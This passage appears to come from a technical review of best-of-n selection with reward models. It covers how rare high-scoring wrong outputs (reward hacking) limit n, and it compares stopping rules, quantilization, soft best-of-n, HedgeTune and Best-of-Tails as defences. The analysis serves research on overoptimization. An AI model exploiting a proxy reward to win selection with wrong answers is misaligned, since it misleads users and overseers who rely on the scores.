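### What a few hundred draws cannot show

The largest n in an experiment limits how rare a failure the experiment can detect. The table gives the chance that a batch of that size includes at least one output of a kind the generator produces once in 1,000 or once in 10,000 draws.

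| Experiment | Judge of true value | Largest n | Class with p = 1 in 1,000 | Class with p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, PPE | Correctness | 32 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness | 256 | 23% | 2.5% |
| Yano and colleagues | Correctness | 8,192 | Practically 100% | 56% |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Gold model | 8,192 | Practically 100% | 56% |
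| Gao and colleagues | Gold model | 60,000 | Practically 100% | 99.8% |

If one answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that always earns the top score, these answers lower accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points at n = 256. The 95% intervals in the mathematics experiment extend 1.5 to 3 points either side of the estimate, so a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed. At n = 60,000, nearly every selected answer would be wrong.

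On school mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy up to n = 256. But accuracy with the 2021 verifier also rose until n reached about 400, so their result can't show whether newer reward models would avoid the decline seen with the older verifier.

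## Choosing n and noticing when it is too large

Choosing n takes more than one measurement, because the average quality of the selected outputs and the chance of a rare disaster depend on different parts of the generator's distribution. A sensible order is to set a maximum n based on how much harm the user can tolerate, measure how true value changes as n increases up to that maximum, and stop where true value starts to fall.

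### A ceiling from the tolerated harm

The chance that best-of-n returns an output from a harmful class of probability p is at most np, so a user who accepts a chance ε of this happening should keep n at or below ε/p. If ε/p is less than 1, even a single draw is too risky, and the user needs a filter or a better generator.

Users usually estimate p by counting harmful outputs in a sample, so the safe choice is to divide ε by the upper limit on p. Suppose a user draws 30,000 answers, checks them all, and will accept a harmful winner 1% of the time.

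| Harmful answers among 30,000 | 95% upper limit on p | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 63 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 47 |
| 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 28 |

If m draws contain no harmful answers, the limit on n is n ≤ εm/3. When the draws come from many prompts that represent actual use, this limits the average chance of a harmful winner, but the chance for the worst prompts can be much higher.

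Checking only the winners takes the same 30,000 draws but just 300 labels. If 300 batches of 100 answers produce 300 harmless winners, the chance of a harmful winner at n = 100 is at most 1%, again with 95% confidence. However, this result applies only to that reward model at that n, whereas a limit on p holds for any reward model and gives a ceiling for any ε.

### True value at every n from one pool

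The next step is to draw one large pool of N outputs for a prompt, score them, label their true value, and sort them by proxy score. The weights that gave the average top score of a pool work for true value too. The output of rank i, counting from the lowest score, has the weight

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

The numerator counts the ways to choose the other n − 1 outputs from those ranked below i, and the denominator counts all the ways to choose n outputs from the pool. The sum of each output's true value times its weight estimates the winner's expected true value. This estimate is unbiased for every n up to N because any n outputs from the pool are a fair sample of n independent draws. When scores tie, Gui and colleagues give each tied output the average true value of its group, which gives the same estimate on average as breaking ties at random.

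For N = 5 and n = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The output of rank 5 wins four of them, rank 4 wins three, rank 3 wins two, rank 2 wins one, and rank 1 never wins. If the true values from rank 1 to rank 5 are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.60.

The same five labels give the whole curve.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
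| Estimated true value of the winner | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The weights can be computed without the binomial coefficients, which become enormous for large pools. The top output's weight is n/N, and multiplying the weight of rank i by (i − n)/(i − 1) gives the weight of rank i − 1.

The estimate for a large n depends on few outputs. When n is much smaller than N, the estimate's standard error for one prompt is roughly √(n/(2N)) times the standard deviation of true value among the top outputs. With N = 1,000 answers that are each correct or incorrect, the error at n = 100 can be as large as 11 percentage points. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces that to about half a point. To judge how well the curve would carry over to new prompts, the user should resample whole prompts with all their answers, as Gui and colleagues do.

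Labelling can also focus on the top-ranked answers, because the winner comes from the top 5/n of the pool more than 99% of the time. For n = 100 and a pool of 10,000, labels for the top 500 answers are nearly enough. Smaller values of n need some labels from lower ranks too, but a random sample of those is sufficient.

### Where to stop

In the five-output example, the curve peaks at n = 2, so that is the best choice. If true value rises and then falls with rank, the first n at which another draw no longer helps is the best n overall, but noise can create false peaks in the estimated curve.

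Picking the highest point on a noisy curve overstates its value, for the same reason that picking the top score does. Choosing n on one set of prompts and measuring the result on another avoids this bias. If several values of n perform about equally well, the smallest is best because it uses the least compute and keeps np lower.

The value curve isn't reliable for n larger than the pool of sampled answers, and even within that range, a good average doesn't rule out rare harm. Ten thousand answers to one prompt are enough to estimate the curve up to about n = 1,000. But if none of those answers is harmful, they support a 1% limit on how often the selected answer is harmful only up to n = 33.

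Improving the reward model may only raise the n at which true value starts to fall. In simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95. The peak in true value moved from n = 12 to n = 32, and the drop from the peak to n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. Each new reward model therefore needs a new measurement of where true value peaks.

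### Signs that n is too large

**The score keeps rising while labelled value stays flat.** If the only problem is Gaussian noise in the score, true value rises by a fixed amount for each extra point of score. Suppose it has risen by 0.5 per point so far. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 raises the average top score by 0.73 standard deviations for Gaussian scores, so with a standard deviation of one point, true value should rise by about 0.37. A much smaller rise, measured precisely enough to exclude 0.37, suggests that the score tracks true value less well at the top. However, accuracy that is already close to 100% flattens even with a good reward model.

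**True value falls in the top percentile.** A simple check is to subtract the average true value of all outputs from that of the top 1% by score. When Gui and colleagues gave Tulu-3 8B both question and answer on the harder mathematics problems, the difference was +5.4 percentage points. With the answer alone, it was −3.1 points. A negative difference is a late warning, because true value may start falling well before it drops below the average. Comparing the top 1% with the next few percent can reveal the decline earlier. The top 1% matters mostly for n around 100, and the top eighth for n around 8.

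**Winners share an unusual feature.** The user can check for this without labels of true value by comparing how often a feature, such as great length or a stock phrase, appears among winners and among ordinary outputs. A large difference is a reason to read those winners, but it doesn't prove a fault, because correct answers also have features in common.

A fixed list of suspicious features isn't enough, because the warning signs differed between the programming and mathematics failures. Among the wrong programs, those with top scores looked more polished. They were typically about 13% longer, with three more lines, and more often contained documentation and explanatory text outside the code. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or assertions that test the code. In the failed mathematics test with Tulu-3, the top answers were shorter than the others and less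 often contained a marked final answer, so a check for excessive length would have missed that failure. Gui and colleagues caution that these are associations and don't show what caused the high scores.

### A cap chosen on labelled data

Gui and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on their 65 PPE combinations of task and reward model. They split the prompts in half. On one half, they compared the average correctness of the four top-scoring answers with that of all 32. If the top four were worse, they chose the n with the highest accuracy from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half, swapped the halves and repeated the process.

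Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised average accuracy by 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Nearly all of this came from the six programming combinations whose top answers were worse than average, where the gain was 9.2 points. Four of the six gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy over all the data was highest at n = 1 in four of the six combinations, though not exactly the same four, so the right advice for those reward models was to stop using best-of-n.

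A cap has not yet been shown to help with reward models that are good on ordinary answers and fail only on the top-scoring ones, which is where it would add most. In all six failing combinations, the reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in only 39 to 54% of pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have detected the problem. Across all combinations, low rank accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the top-four comparison did.

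The rule assumes that future answers resemble the labelled ones. The Llama-3-8B programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13.0 percentage points more likely than average to be correct, but the Claude 3 Haiku programs it scored highest were 12.7 points less likely. A cap on n chosen for one generator can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same reward model and task. If the rule keeps n = 32 for a given combination of generator, reward model and task, that does not justify using a larger n.

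### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. As answers arrive, it works as follows:

1. After at least 32 answers, fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores.
2. Treat the group with the higher mean as correct answers and the other as incorrect.
3. If the lower group has the larger standard deviation, calculate the n at which its top score should catch up, using the crossover formula from the theory of incorrect scores with a larger spread.
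4. Stop if the number of answers drawn has reached that n, and return the highest-scoring answer so far.

The table shows accuracy when the user planned to draw 8,192 answers, for the same four reward models and hacking cases as before.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with stopping | Hacking cases, no stopping | Hacking cases, with stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
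| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a useful amount of computation with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it is weak protection against hacking. In the hacking cases, stopping at n = 32 gave between 15.7 and 25.2%, better than the rule for all four reward models. One likely reason is that the crossover formula can give an n far past the peak.

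The rule can also mix up the two groups, because incorrect answers had the higher mean score in 11% of problem instances. In most of these, the incorrect group also had the larger spread, so the rule would not stop and would do no harm. But in 1.4% of all instances, correct answers had the lower mean and the larger spread, so stopping could prevent a later recovery. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduces that share to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of instances in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

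The rule also fails, for a different reason, when a rare class of answers has enormous scores. One such answer hardly changes a mixture fitted to thousands of scores, and the rule returns it if it appears before the stopping point. The rule also works poorly when the scores don't form two roughly Gaussian groups, which Yano and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

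A user can choose less aggressively among the outputs instead of lowering n. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which chooses at random from the top fraction q of the generator's distribution. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as probable and the rest are never chosen, so the average harm of any kind is at most 1/q times the generator's own.

In practice, the user draws n outputs and picks one at random from the top k, so q = k/n. Each output has at most a 1/k chance of being selected, so the chance of returning one from a class with probability p is at most np/k. With k = 10 and n = 100, an output from a class with probability 1 in 10,000 is returned at most 0.1% of the time, compared with about 1% for best-of-100. Unlike best-of-n, the method doesn't become riskier as n grows if q stays fixed.

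For a given limit on the likelihood ratio, no rule has a higher average proxy score than quantilization, which already gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit permits. Comparing it with best-of-n therefore shows how much safety any rule can gain without losing score. With Gaussian scores, the top 10 of 100 draws average 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as best-of-15. The limit on the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 10, but this takes nearly seven times as many draws. The reduction is also about a third at larger n. Any larger gain in worst-case safety requires a lower average score.

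### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and selects one, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

Soft best-of-n weights answers exponentially by score, so the size of a mistaken score matters a lot. Suppose λ = 1 and a batch contains 99 ordinary answers with standard Gaussian scores, whose weights add up to about 163. A bad answer with a score of 3 has a weight of 20, so the method selects it 11% of the time. This rises to 48% if its score is 5, and to over 99% if its score is 10. Soft best-of-n therefore helps with modest scoring errors but hardly at all with very large ones.

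Replacing scores with their quantiles removes this problem. Gui and colleagues tested a quantile version on the PPE answers, choosing λ on labelled data. It gained 0.68 percentage points over best-of-32, while the cap gained 0.85, and the difference was not statistically clear. The two methods gained almost the same amount in the six failing combinations.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The density of the selected output's quantile u is (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)). For uniformly distributed scores, the method's KL divergence from the generator is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to achieve the same average score.

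This is only a small improvement on best-of-n. On the same scale, the KL formula puts best-of-n within about 0.02 nats of the smallest divergence at n = 2 or 3, and within 0.0001 at n = 100. Best-of-Poisson allows finer adjustment, because the average number of draws need not be a whole number. But its density reaches μ + 1 at the top, which is also the average number of draws, so it protects no better than best-of-n against a rare top-ranked class.

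The table compares the rules for standard Gaussian scores.

| Rule | Draws | Average score | Most that an output's probability can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 2.51 | 100 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 99 | 100 on average | 2.51 | 100 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 1.73 | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| Soft best-of-100 on quantiles, λ = 10 | 100 | 1.5 | About 10 |
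| Soft best-of-100 on scores, λ = 1 | 100 | 1.0 | Up to 100 |

Best-of-10 has the same worst-case limit as quantilization from the top tenth and scores only 0.19 standard deviations lower, with a tenth of the draws. As a precaution against an unknown rare class, lowering n usually takes less computation than quantilizing.

### Tuning with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, tunes the parameter of best-of-n, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson using outputs that have both proxy scores and true values. It converts the scores to quantiles and searches for the parameter value at which the slope of expected true value with respect to that parameter is zero. For soft best-of-n, whose parameter is λ, this happens when quantile and true value are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. While the correlation is positive, raising λ still increases expected true value.

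One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the true value set to fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5%. From about n = 50 upward, tuned soft best-of-n had a true value 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n at the same n. The comparison favours the tuned method, because someone with the same labels could also have used them to choose a smaller n for ordinary best-of-n.

They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score eventually fell, tuning λ kept it at its peak. For a proxy whose scores always conflicted with the gold model's, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

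HedgeTune needs true values for the calibration outputs, so, like the pool estimate, it can't account for unseen classes. It also assumes that the curve turns at most once, which doesn't hold for every true value. A point where the slope is zero can be a low point or one of several peaks, so the user should compare the estimated true value at every candidate setting.

### Pessimistic selection and Best-of-Tails

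In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism, which penalizes the χ² divergence (the average squared likelihood ratio under the generator, minus 1). In the ideal result, an output's likelihood ratio rises linearly with its score above some cutoff, instead of exponentially.

An error bound used by Hsu and colleagues explains the choice of penalty. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs is e, its average error on the selected outputs is at most e times the square root of the average squared likelihood ratio. For best-of-n without ties, the average squared ratio is n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. If true value runs from 0 to 1 and e is 0.02, the winner's average error is at most 0.14 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the bound is 1.4, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of true value. For a random choice from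 the top tenth, the bound is 0.06 however many outputs the user draws.

The drawback is a lower proxy score. In the form that Hsu and colleagues analyze, an output's weight is its score on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to best-of-2 if scores are spread evenly over that range. A higher cutoff makes selection more aggressive. With a cutoff at the 90th percentile, the selected output has a mean quantile of 0.967 and the likelihood ratio is at most 20. Best-of-29 and a random choice from the top fifteenth of outputs have the same mean quantile, with maximum likelihood ratios of 29 and 15 respectively.

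Best-of-Tails adjusts its caution for each prompt. It uses the Tsallis divergence, which includes KL and χ² as special cases, so its weights can range from exponential to linear. For an input of 10, the exponential rule gives a weight of about 22,000, the linear rule gives 11, and a rule halfway between them gives 36. Best-of-Tails estimates the shape of the upper tail from the sampled scores, and becomes more cautious when many answers score near the maximum and less cautious when few do.

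Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails improved on fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference evaluations, for a range of generators and reward models. It needs no labels when in use, but it has to judge from the scores alone whether high scores can be trusted. The scores are weak evidence for this, since the spread of the upper scores failed to identify the harmful combinations in the PPE data. Gui and colleagues could not test Best-of-Tails itself on those data because the scores had no known maximum. If the estimated tail wrongly indicates that high scores are trustworthy, the method selects aggressively on prompts where it should be cautious.
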